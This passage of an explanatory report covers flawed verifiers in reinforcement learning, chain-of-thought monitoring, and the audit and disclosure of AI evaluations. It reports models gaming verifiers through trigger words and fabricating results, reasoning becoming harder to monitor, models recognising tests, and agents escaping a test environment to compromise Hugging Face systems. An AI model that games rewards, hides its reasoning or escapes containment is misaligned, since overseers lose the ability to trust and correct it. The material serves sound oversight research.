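With the first verifier, an incorrect answer earns at most 0.1 on average, however the model writes it. With the second, any answer containing the phrase earns 1, the same as a correct answer. If the model learns to use the phrase every time, the wrong-accept rate rises to 100% and J falls to zero. The maker's reported 10% wrong-accept rate was accurate when the maker measured it.

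Egashira and colleagues tested both kinds of error on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because a program can calculate the right answer, they could start with a perfect verifier, add one error at a time, and track true accuracy. They trained the open models Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with each error. Before training, the models got 20.6% and 16.2% of the sums right.

| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
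|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of incorrect answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

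Random errors mostly slowed learning, although OLMo3-7B finished 13.5 points lower when the verifier randomly rejected half of its correct answers. Qwen3-1.7B finished at 85.6% in one run and 0.6% in another, depending on the single word "python". Both runs started from the same model, so the second also destroyed most of the model's initial ability.

The two trigger words had different effects because only "python" changed how the model worked through the sum. With "Certainly", the model added the word and then solved the sum as usual. It stopped improving because almost every response earned the full reward. With "python", the model began to write code that it could not run, and then made up the result.

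Systematic wrong rejects did far less harm, because a model can learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English, so the wrong-reject rate started near 100%. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo3-7B learned to write answers that the language detector misidentified, and both then improved at the task. But if a verifier rejects every answer in some subject, the model has nothing to learn from in that subject.

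### Why the same error harms one model and not another

To predict which triggers do harm, Egashira and colleagues calculated each trigger's "conditional advantage", the average amount by which responses containing the trigger score above or below their group. They calculated it from the model's responses before training, scored with the perfect verifier. They then trained models with different three-word phrases as triggers.

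| Phrase that earns a reward | Share of responses containing it before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |

"Reason step by" and "let me verify" both appear in worse-than-average responses, but only "reason step by", the more common phrase, caused a collapse. The model trained to use it repeated its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" was rare enough that the model learned to answer correctly without it. The other two phrases appear in better-than-average responses, so the model learned to use them along with sound arithmetic, and accuracy stalled at a moderate level. Each result comes from a single run, and the tests covered only phrases that appeared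 in 5% to 15% of responses.

Both factors depend on the model. When the researchers repeated the "python" experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the model never wrote the word during training, so the wrong-accept rate stayed at zero and training went normally. The same flaw in the same verifier had ruined two other models. The verifier's maker can disclose the flaw but cannot know how it will affect a model that somebody else trains.

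Training on a verifier with a higher J can even give a worse model. Egashira and colleagues changed a verifier that accepts near misses on both sides of the right answer so that it accepts them on only one side. The new verifier wrongly accepted fewer answers at the start, so its J was higher, but models trained on it did worse, probably because it pushed them to guess consistently too high or too low.

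Some real verifiers, such as the cascade that Xin tested, have tolerances like these. In the experiments with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, accuracy stalled with the cascade's tolerance of 0.01% and collapsed with each larger tolerance. The sums had long decimal answers, which make near misses easier to produce than small whole-number answers do.

Some results depended on how reliably the "python" trigger worked. When it worked 80% of the time, training slowed but did not fully collapse, and when it worked half the time, the models did not exploit it. The main pattern held across three repeats, two other training methods and a larger model, OLMo3-32B, but all the experiments used the same kind of sum and errors designed by the researchers.

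Evidence from verifiers with natural flaws is mixed. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a language model judged mathematics answers and five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly because the model learned that empty answers passed. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines a programming benchmark's test suites, which accept some incorrect programs. According to Gupta and Joshi, these flaws raised the reward during training but did not change accuracy on new problems, and incorrect programs did not pass more often over 800 steps. A gap in the tests for one problem gives the model no trick it can use on other problems.

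### Error rates that move as the model improves

A model can also change a verifier's error rate without exploiting anything. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models answer 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The same models then judged the answers without seeing the answer key. Mistakes were harder to detect when a stronger model had written the answer.

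Gupta and Joshi report that the verifier's true negative rate, the share of incorrect answers it rejects, fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the answering model got stronger, so its wrong-accept rate rose from 32% to 83%. If the wrong-reject rate were 10% throughout, J, which is one minus the two error rates, would fall from 0.58 to 0.07, and a verifier that was useful for training a weak model would be nearly useless for a strong one.

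Zhou and colleagues measured this outside reinforcement learning by comparing different models, none of which had trained on the verifier's decisions. Their verifiers had no reference answers. A verifier that compares a final answer with a key may hold up better, because a convincing argument does not change whether the two match. Gupta and Joshi treat the idea that such verifiers also drift as a hypothesis.

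Wrong rejects also become more common as problems get harder. In the same study, the verifiers rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A developer who switches to harder problems as the model improves will therefore see more wrong rejects, even if the verifier and the model's style stay the same.

A few studies have measured drift during training. In one that the survey cites, the model received a reward when its answer matched the majority vote of its own answers. The accuracy of the rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising. Mahmoud and colleagues tested a weak and a strong rubric verifier in medicine, and only the weak one drifted.

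*VeriCUA* (2026) shows how a user can track a verifier's accuracy during training by logging its verdicts. The verifier is a language model that judges whether an agent has completed a task on a computer, and it can send a second model into the software to look for more evidence. The researchers compared every verdict in two training runs with the result of a program that checks the task directly. A verifier trained for this job agreed with the program on 81.4% of verdicts, while one given only written instructions agreed on 77.8%. The trained verifier's lead narrowed from 4.2 percentage points in the first half of training to 3.2 in the second.

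The paper reports wrong-reject rates of 4.6% and 10.0% for the two verifiers but gives no wrong-accept rates. Wrong rejects and unresolved verdicts can account for at most about 5 of the trained verifier's 18.6 points of disagreement, so most of its mistakes must have been wrong accepts, the kind of error a model could learn to exploit.

*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, argues that a verifier can agree with people about a robot's ordinary behaviour and still fail on the behaviour that training leads to. According to the survey, researchers rarely report both how often a verifier agrees with people and how much it helps training.

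Developers also train models against detectors when they use them to discourage reward hacking. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that monitors with random errors performed as well as or better than realistic monitors of similar accuracy, and that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted its performance during training. They trained only one small model, and they created the random errors by flipping true labels, which developers would not have in practice.

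Measurements made before training can still help predict its results. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. For the leaky test suites, checking 16 programs per problem was enough to predict where the tests would reward wrong code. But accuracy is a weaker predictor among verifiers that are already fairly good. A classifier much more accurate than Math-Verify improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

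### What the maker can report and what only the user can

Gupta and Joshi end with a list of items that researchers should report whenever they train a model on a verifier's decisions. The list is divided below between makers and users of verifiers, based on whether an item requires a training run, which the maker usually has not seen. Gupta and Joshi do not make this division.

| Item to report | Maker, before release | User, during or after training |
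|---|---|---|
| Verifier's name and version | Yes | Records the version used |
| How it extracts answers, and what it covers | Yes, for every setting | Records the setting used |
| How much it judges at once, and its output limit | Yes | Records any change |
| Grader used for the final evaluation | No | Yes |
| Wrong-accept and wrong-reject rates, or J with an interval, on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training | No | Yes |
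| Whether errors are random or follow a pattern, with wrong accepts and wrong rejects tested separately | Yes, on constructed cases | Yes, for patterns that appear in training |
| Deliberate attempts to fool a verifier that is a language model | Yes | Can repeat them |
| Rate of invalid responses | Only on test outputs | Yes |
| True reward alongside the training reward | No | Yes |
| Results for the final and the best version of the model | No | Yes |
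| Success within several attempts as well as on the first | No | Yes |
| Several runs, or the variation between them | No | Yes |
| No reliance on entropy (how varied the outputs are) as a sign of health | No | Yes |
| More than one family of models | Only with trial training | Yes |
| Comparison runs that reward answers at random or for their format | Only with trial training | Yes |
| Benchmarks newer than the model, and a test for memorised problems | No | Yes |
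| Results for each problem and category | Error rates by category | Accuracy by problem and category |
| For rewards without an answer key, the accuracy of the rewards as well as of the labels | No | Yes |
| Audited reference answers | Yes, if the maker supplies them | Yes, if the user supplies them |
| Filtering of training examples from other models by true reward | No | Yes |
| Published verdicts and code | Yes, from the maker's tests | Yes, from the training run |

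Makers can fill in most of the items that describe the verifier itself, and they can look for exploitable errors before anyone trains on the tool. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* presents this search as a routine engineering test and finds that realistic bugs in verifiers tend to create whole regions of wrong accepts, which an automated search can find. But such a search gives no upper bound on the errors that remain. In one study from the survey, researchers retrained a judge to resist the inputs that had fooled it. This prevented all eight collapses they had seen, but a new search still found inputs that the improved judge accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

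Only the user can fill in the item that bears most directly on exploitable errors, the verifier's error rates on the model's own outputs. This requires a source of correct verdicts, such as human graders or a slower and better verifier, but only for a sample of outputs. If 10% of the answers the verifier accepts are wrong, a random sample of 30 accepted answers has a 96% chance of including at least one wrong one. Checking such a sample every 50 steps or so would have exposed the collapse in the "python" experiment, where nearly every accepted answer was eventually wrong.

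Users can also include correct verdicts in training. Egashira and colleagues found that using the perfect verifier on one step in ten mostly fixed the errors that had made accuracy stall. For the "python" trigger, they needed it on every second step. In most of these runs the model kept producing the trigger, so the flawed verifier's wrong-accept rate still rose to nearly 100%.

A model's improvement after training on the verifier doesn't show that the verifier's decisions caused it, so a comparison with random rewards is needed. In one study, rewards given at random improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on a mathematics benchmark, and correct rewards improved it by 29.1. Researchers still disagree about why random rewards helped. One suggestion is that the model had seen the problems before. Given the first 60% of a problem's text, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the benchmark,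 compared with 3.8% for a Llama model.

The item about rewards without an answer key exists because labels and rewards can differ widely in accuracy. In another study, only 37% of the majority-vote labels were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct, because wrong answers seldom matched a wrong majority. A user who checked only the labels would think the rewards were much less accurate than they were.

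A maker could fill in more of the table by training several models against the verifier and publishing the results. This would be an improvement, since 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. But the experiments with "python" show that the results still wouldn't settle what happens with other models.

Tool makers can at least separate the limits that training doesn't change from those it may. A disclosure for the cascade that Xin tested might read: "This verifier accepts any number within 0.01% of the right answer, whichever model produced it. It wrongly accepted 16.0% of the off-by-one answers in our test, but that rate depends on the answers and may rise during training. We have not trained a model with this verifier. Anyone who does should check samples of accepted answers throughout training."

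## What developers and auditors disclose, who checks it and what is withheld

Researchers who test verifiers usually describe their cases in enough detail for others to repeat the work. The companies that build the most capable AI models test them largely with private tools and data, so outsiders depend on what the companies choose to report. The main document is the system card, which a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) is part of an effort to publish shorter reports in between.

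### Limits that developers admit

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, raised the company's rating of the risk that misaligned models will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, not to a worse score on an alignment test. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, kept the rating at "low".

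Both cards refer readers to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August, which lists four limits of the company's case on misalignment:

- Models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes.
- Relevant abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models are scaled up.
- Models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.
- Some misalignment that appears only in particular contexts may be harder to find, and more harmful, than Anthropic expects.

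Anthropic could quantify the limitation that test recognition creates by publishing how differently its models behave in test-like and ordinary contexts, as Vishwarupe and colleagues propose.

These limits matter for Anthropic's claim that severe misalignment that affects a model in all contexts, and that the company does not know about, is "very unlikely". Anthropic bases this claim on four arguments, each of which on its own supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The arguments draw on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the training processes used for the current models, and the alignment assessment.

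Four modest arguments can together make a strong case if they would fail for different reasons. Suppose each argument has a one in five chance of wrongly clearing a misaligned model. If the arguments are independent, all four will do so 0.16% of the time. If they share a weakness, the figure could be as high as 20%. A model's ability to recognize tests could be such a weakness. It would undermine the alignment assessment, and also the experience with earlier models if Anthropic judged those models with similar tests.

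*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites two more specific admissions by Anthropic. The company reviews its training environments, the simulated tasks on which it rewards a model, for any that might encourage the model to seek power. It has not measured how well this review works, and some faulty environments got through. Its automated alignment tests also did not detect severe misalignment in Hacker-Opus, its reward-seeking model, although Hacker-Opus was strongly inclined to take part in a simulated version of a real attack. In that attack, in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised Hugging Face's production systems.

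These two admissions are more useful than the four general limits because each admission identifies the tool that failed, but neither includes a miss rate.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each disclosed that monitoring a model's written reasoning has become harder. Many current models write out this reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers use a monitor, usually another AI model, to read it for signs of misbehaviour such as a plan to cheat. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models. OpenAI also found that Astra could do many more tasks without any written reasoning, and had more control over its written reasoning than two earlier models had. Google DeepMind called monitoring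 of its Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging compared to past models", although the reasoning was still legible.

A monitor's catch rate may be lower on Astra than on an older model, even if nobody has changed the monitor. A model that can control its reasoning isn't necessarily hiding anything, but Davies and Bearman think a model would probably need that control to mislead a monitor on purpose.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi tentatively agreed with the company that the risk from misalignment was still low, but objected that its risk ratings in general come down to judgement. In one test on biological threats, no report that expert teams produced with the model's help scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but thezvi found no statement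 of what result would have crossed the threshold. Under the method of Zhao and colleagues, an auditor would have decided this before looking at any evidence.

### Five indicators for monitoring a model's reasoning

Davies and Bearman compared what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose about chain-of-thought monitoring, using system cards and research published up to mid-October 2026. They treat monitoring as dependent on five conditions and ask developers to report an indicator for each. The reasoning must exist, people must be able to read it, it must reflect what the model did, the monitor must catch harmful behaviour in it, and reading it must add something that watching the model's actions does not.

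| Indicator | What the developer would disclose | Rating of all three developers |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party access | Terms on which qualified outsiders can read the raw reasoning and check relevant details of the model's architecture | Partial |
| Naturalness | How easily people can follow the reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 4 | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Results from several tests of whether the text reflects the model's real reasoning | Partial |
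| Detection | Share of harmful behaviours that evade the monitoring system in standard scenarios | Partial |
| Uplift | How much better a monitor does when it can read the reasoning as well as the actions | Full |

A developer who reports only one test of faithfulness leaves two kinds of failure unexamined, because a model's written reasoning can mislead in three ways. The model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. Testers can look for this by planting a cue that changes the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. The text may also serve only to support calculations that happen inside the model, so testers alter it and see whether performance suffers. A model may also hide information in its choice of words. If rewording the text without changing its apparent meaning makes the model do worse, the original wording probably carried hidden information.

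The ratings are coarse. "Partial" can mean that a developer tests only one domain, publishes its results in a research paper instead of a system card, or gives summaries instead of raw data. Google DeepMind, for example, does not systematically report faithfulness in its safety reports but has studied it in separate research. It receives the same rating as Anthropic and OpenAI, which publish faithfulness results with their models. A "full" rating does not make results comparable, since the three developers measure uplift on different tasks with different metrics.

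Uplift is easy to misread without the catch rates behind it. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of harmful runs when it reads the model's reasoning and 60% when it sees only the actions, an uplift of 30 percentage points, and the uplift falls to 2 points for the next model. The monitor may now catch 90% with the reasoning and 88% without it, because it has become better at judging actions. Or it may catch 62% with the reasoning and 60% without it, because the reasoning is no longer informative. The monitor catches fewer harmful runs than before only in the second case, so developers need to report both catch rates alongside the uplift.

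Davies and Bearman also leave out how much of a model's activity the monitor reads. A monitor that reads half of all harmful runs and catches 90% of those it reads catches 45% overall. OpenAI has said its monitoring would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face if it had been running at the time.

To choose its indicators, the paper scores 21 candidates from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as how informative each candidate is and how easily outsiders can verify it. It defines only the scores 1 and 5, so the middle scores rest on judgement. The first author of the original version assigned the scores and the second reviewed them. They also consulted about ten researchers, but nobody scored the candidates independently. The paper therefore describes the exact rankings as indicative.

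The caveats affect at least one choice that matters for documenting blind spots. Under the condition that a monitor must catch harm, detection rate scored 19 and real incidents in which behaviour got past a monitor scored 18. The one-point difference comes from the criterion of whether a validated measurement method exists. Detection rate got a 3 on it and incidents got a 2, but neither score is defined. Davies and Bearman describe incidents as the most direct evidence of failure, but expect developers to resist publishing them. Developers who adopt the five indicators will therefore mostly report how their monitors perform in planned scenarios.

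The list also omits the causes of decline. The best-documented cause of hidden reasoning is training that penalises certain content in the reasoning, which can teach a model to hide its intentions. It scored 12, because outsiders can't verify what happened in training and companies treat it as a trade secret. A reader of the five indicators could see a monitor getting worse without learning that the developer's own training caused the decline.

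Davies and Bearman do not prescribe particular tests, partly so that developers have no fixed target to optimise for. But this means two developers can both comply and publish figures that nobody can compare.

They hope disclosure will make it embarrassing for companies to let monitoring decline. Astra is the best test of this so far. OpenAI's admission drew a lot of criticism, including from a US senator, but the company still released the model.

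### What published evaluations leave out

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, studied reporting on a much larger scale. They combined public databases into a record of about 102,000 results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and checked what information came with each result. Most of the benchmarks are ordinary tests of ability, but someone reading a reward-hacking detector's error rate would need the same kinds of information.

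The record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on output length, for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where developers and outsiders had reported comparable results, developers had filled in 0.0% of these settings and outsiders 16.6%. The typical benchmark had documentation for only 10.7% of the items that Reuel and colleagues look for.

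For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. These cases may not be typical, because organisations probably choose well-known models and benchmarks when they repeat evaluations. Different settings could explain many of the differences, but readers often can't check this because the settings aren't reported.

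The figures cover only what automated pipelines could extract into databases. A setting that a developer mentioned in a long PDF may count as missing, so the gaps in the original reports could be smaller. Either way, a reader who relies on leaderboards is unlikely to see the setting.

Headline scores can also leave out what was tested. In one example, a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on the benchmark "MATH" was its accuracy on the advanced section of a 500-problem version. Reuel and colleagues record such scores by section and metric, and attach any warnings there. A detector's maker could do the same, so that its catch rate for rewritten tests is not mistaken for its catch rate for reward hacking in general when someone copies the number into a table.

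### Outside reviewers and what they rely on

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how outsiders checked leading developers as of December 2025. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. System cards sometimes mentioned them only in general terms, left out their methods or did not name them, so readers couldn't ask them what they had done. Evaluators worked under confidential contracts, and developers could influence the timing and scope of the work and what the evaluators published. The reviews also covered systems at a single point in time, while companies kept changing them.

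Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much an auditor has to rely on the company's own claims. Yin's levels for verifiers grade what a "pass" can guarantee about an output, so an audit could get a high assurance level and still rely on a detector that Yin would place at the lowest level.

- Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all leading developers.
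- Level 2 gives auditors more non-public information, relies less on company statements, and covers risks across the whole company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

They also want every audit report to state its scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Each finding would list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically if any assumption stopped being true. For example, a finding about a monitor could expire when the developer changes the monitor or releases a model with less readable reasoning.

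Financial auditing shows why disclosing blind spots matters. The public tends to believe that a clean audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise much less. Auditors at Enron and Wirecard failed badly, and Brundage and colleagues link such failures to audit firms that depend on a few large clients for most of their revenue.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what current practice can achieve. Brundage and colleagues count an earlier review, of a sabotage report, among the first level 1 audits. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* says that Anthropic shared an unredacted version of its Claude Opus 4.6 report and other material. METR found the evidence generally clear, asked for more analysis in places, and discussed the passages that Anthropic planned to remove.

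In March, METR (2026) published separate reviews of the February and March versions of the report, because Anthropic had revised it after METR saw it. METR recommended the review of the February version, which shows what an outsider thought of the company's argument before the company could improve it. In May, METR (2026) also reviewed the section on the automation of research in Anthropic's February risk report. That section argues that the risk of catastrophe is very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the report does not adequately support this. METR was judging the argument, so its conclusion doesn't mean that the risk is high.

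*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a blog post by thezvi, later reported a similar split, in which METR questioned the methods of a risk report but agreed that the risk was low. A reader who saw only the shared conclusion would miss this criticism. Because the developer assembles the evidence in such reviews, a reviewer can find errors in the developer's case but may miss a failure the developer never looked for.

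Embedded assessments are meant to reduce this dependence. Charnock and colleagues define them as reviews in which independent evaluators get access like an employee's to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. In March 2026 one METR staff member spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR said some would have been very hard to find without technical knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

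Access can still be narrow. After the attack on Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents had behaved. They could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

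Embedded evaluators could also examine objectives while a model is still learning them. They could test a random sample of training environments to see whether a model can game them, and compare versions of the model saved during training. Charnock and colleagues cite evidence that OpenAI's o3 mentioned being evaluated in 2% of cases early in one stage of training and in more than 20% later. A tendency to scheme can grow and then disappear from the written reasoning. An outsider who tests only the released model would not see either change happen.

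The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedded assessments in September 2026. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous reviews, with a senior employee responsible for responding to findings and a way to escalate inadequate responses to the board or a similar body. METR took part in all the outside reviews described here, so a type of failure that METR tends to overlook could go undetected in several of them.

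### Publication rights, redactions and exit clauses

An evaluator with deep access learns things that a company has good reason to keep secret. Charnock and colleagues set out four levels of publication.

| What evaluators publish | What readers learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing, not even that a review took place | No public pressure to fix problems |
| A notice | The developer, the purpose and the dates | Readers may take the review itself as a pass |
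| A summary report | Scope, main findings, access, limitations and recommendations | Readers cannot judge the evidence |
| A detailed report | The same, plus methods, evidence and open questions | More work, and more risk of exposing weaknesses or secrets |

They recommend detailed reports at least every three months. The developer would get a limited time to correct factual errors and could redact only sensitive information, while the evaluator would keep editorial control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a similar rule, under which a company could remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable. The hard cases will probably concern commercial sensitivity, since a poor test result can hurt sales.

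Some agreements could include an exit clause, which lets the developer block publication of the findings while still disclosing the purpose and dates of the review. Charnock and colleagues think this could persuade more companies to take part, but it distorts the public record. If 20 reviews produce 15 favourable and five unfavourable reports, and developers block four of the unfavourable ones, the public sees 16 reports, of which 94% are favourable, when the true share is 75%. Readers can at least see from the four bare notices that findings are missing, though a company might also block a report for a legitimate security reason.

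Readers of a redacted report can't tell whether a blacked-out passage contains an employee's name or the main reason to doubt the conclusion. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators state whether any redaction is material to their conclusions. Such a statement might read, "We removed the wording of 40 test prompts. Our catch rates include those prompts, and our conclusions do not depend on the wording. We also removed a finding about which systems the monitor reads. Without that finding, readers will probably rate the monitoring as stronger than we do."

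METR's evaluation of GPT-5 offers a precedent for describing redactions. In an online comment, Sato, one of the people involved, listed what the evaluators had removed, including details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Sato added that none of the redactions had affected the conclusions. Such an account is only as trustworthy as the evaluator, but readers learn far more from it than from a blacked-out passage.

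Redaction practices still vary. OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information from the report on the Hugging Face attack except an agreed description of the engagement, though the report discusses how significant the redactions are. Four companies provided information for METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which did not need their approval. But METR removed some supporting context without marking each place, so readers can't tell which passages might read differently with the full evidence.

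### Legal duties

Charnock and colleagues describe two sets of rules that require outside evaluation. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" carry out model evaluations. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to publish a framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply.

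Neither the EU clause on external evaluators nor the audit duty in the Illinois law, by itself, requires anyone to publish how often tests miss hidden objectives. The EU clause specifies who does the testing. Under the Illinois law, an auditor checks whether a company has met the law's requirements, and a company could meet them with tests that often miss such objectives.

According to a comparison by Brundage and colleagues, the EU Code fully covers unintended behaviour by AI systems, a category that includes misaligned objectives, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover it only in part.

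### The case for and against publishing details

The main argument for publishing a blind spot in detail is that others can then check it and help fix it. FlowDroid's developers accepted a fix from Bonett and colleagues for a flaw missing from the tool's documentation. The maintainers of Commit0 removed the project history from their benchmark after outsiders showed that agents were copying from it.

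Private reports can also lead to repairs. METR found serious weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring, and Anthropic acted quickly on some of them. But a private report reaches only one company, and tools built for the same purpose often share flaws, as the Android analysers did. If researchers had told only one toolmaker, users of the other analysers would still have been exposed.

Detail also lets readers judge whether a developer is being candid. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the August report moderately reassuring, but only if the company had not silently left out the worst of it. Publishing more evidence would let readers rely less on that assumption.

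The case for withholding is strongest when publishing details would expose someone else. In October 2026 Anthropic reported four categories of unintended actions by its models, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. It did not name the organisations involved, partly because they had asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing vulnerabilities in their systems. It also gave less detail about each case than it otherwise would have. It notified every government agency concerned.

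Models may also learn from what people publish about a tool. The best evidence is an experiment by Marks and colleagues, in which a model tended to exploit a newly invented reward-model error after reading an article about it. The researchers designed the experiment to produce this behaviour, so it shows that a published description can guide a model, but not how often this happens by accident.

Published test cases can also lose their value, because a model that saw them in training may do well only by remembering them. This seems to have happened with a mathematics benchmark that one Qwen model could partly recite.

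Companies have other reasons for secrecy. Competitors could use a model's raw reasoning to train their own models, the reasoning sometimes contains dangerous information, and courts could demand documents that a company has shared. A company could restrict access to the material for these reasons and still disclose that a tool failed, and how often.

How much secrecy helps depends on how a model could discover the flaw. In the "python" experiment by Egashira and colleagues, models found the verifier's flaw by trial and error, without reading about it. Secrecy therefore gives little protection if developers train models on a verifier's decisions, and it leaves other users unaware of the flaws. It is more useful for a detector or audit that stays out of training, because a model gets no repeated feedback from it and might learn about its flaws only by reading about them.

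These examples don't show how often a published blind spot gets repaired and how often it gets exploited. Developers and auditors can disclose blind spots without settling that question, because they can give different readers different amounts of detail.

### Disclosure in stages

Several of these proposals already give different audiences different levels of detail. Brundage and colleagues would give the public a summarised or redacted report and give the full version to the board, executives and sometimes regulators. Davies and Bearman would limit raw reasoning to qualified outsiders such as embedded evaluators, governments and accredited researchers. For a tool that checks objectives, the stages could look like this.

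| Audience | What the maker discloses | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Public | The class of failure, the tool's version, the number of cases tested and missed, and whether anything material is missing | Deciding how far to trust a "clean" verdict |
| Makers of similar tools | The cause of the failure | Checking whether their own tools share it |
| Auditors | The test cases, instructions, thresholds and transcripts | Repeating the measurement |
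| Board, and regulators in some cases | The full report | Requiring action |
| Public, after a repair | The cases, if they no longer help anyone get past a tool in use | Checking the repair and testing other tools |

The arrangement works only if the auditors repeat the measurement. Otherwise, the public figures are as unchecked as the vendors' claims in MITRE's coverage files. Makers also need a deadline for repairs, or the last stage may never happen. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators recommend a repair period and later check whether the developer has dealt with the problem.

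The maker also has to decide how precisely to name the failure. Suppose Plover, the made-up detector described earlier, catches 11 of 50 cases of a hack that its maker thinks is too easy to copy if named. The maker could group these cases with 150 others in a broader class, of which Plover catches 141. The public record would then show 152 of 200, or 76%, and a user would have no reason to suspect that Plover catches one hack only 22% of the time. The maker could instead publish the 76% along with the lowest rate for any single hack in the class, 22% on 50 cases, and name the hack only to auditors.
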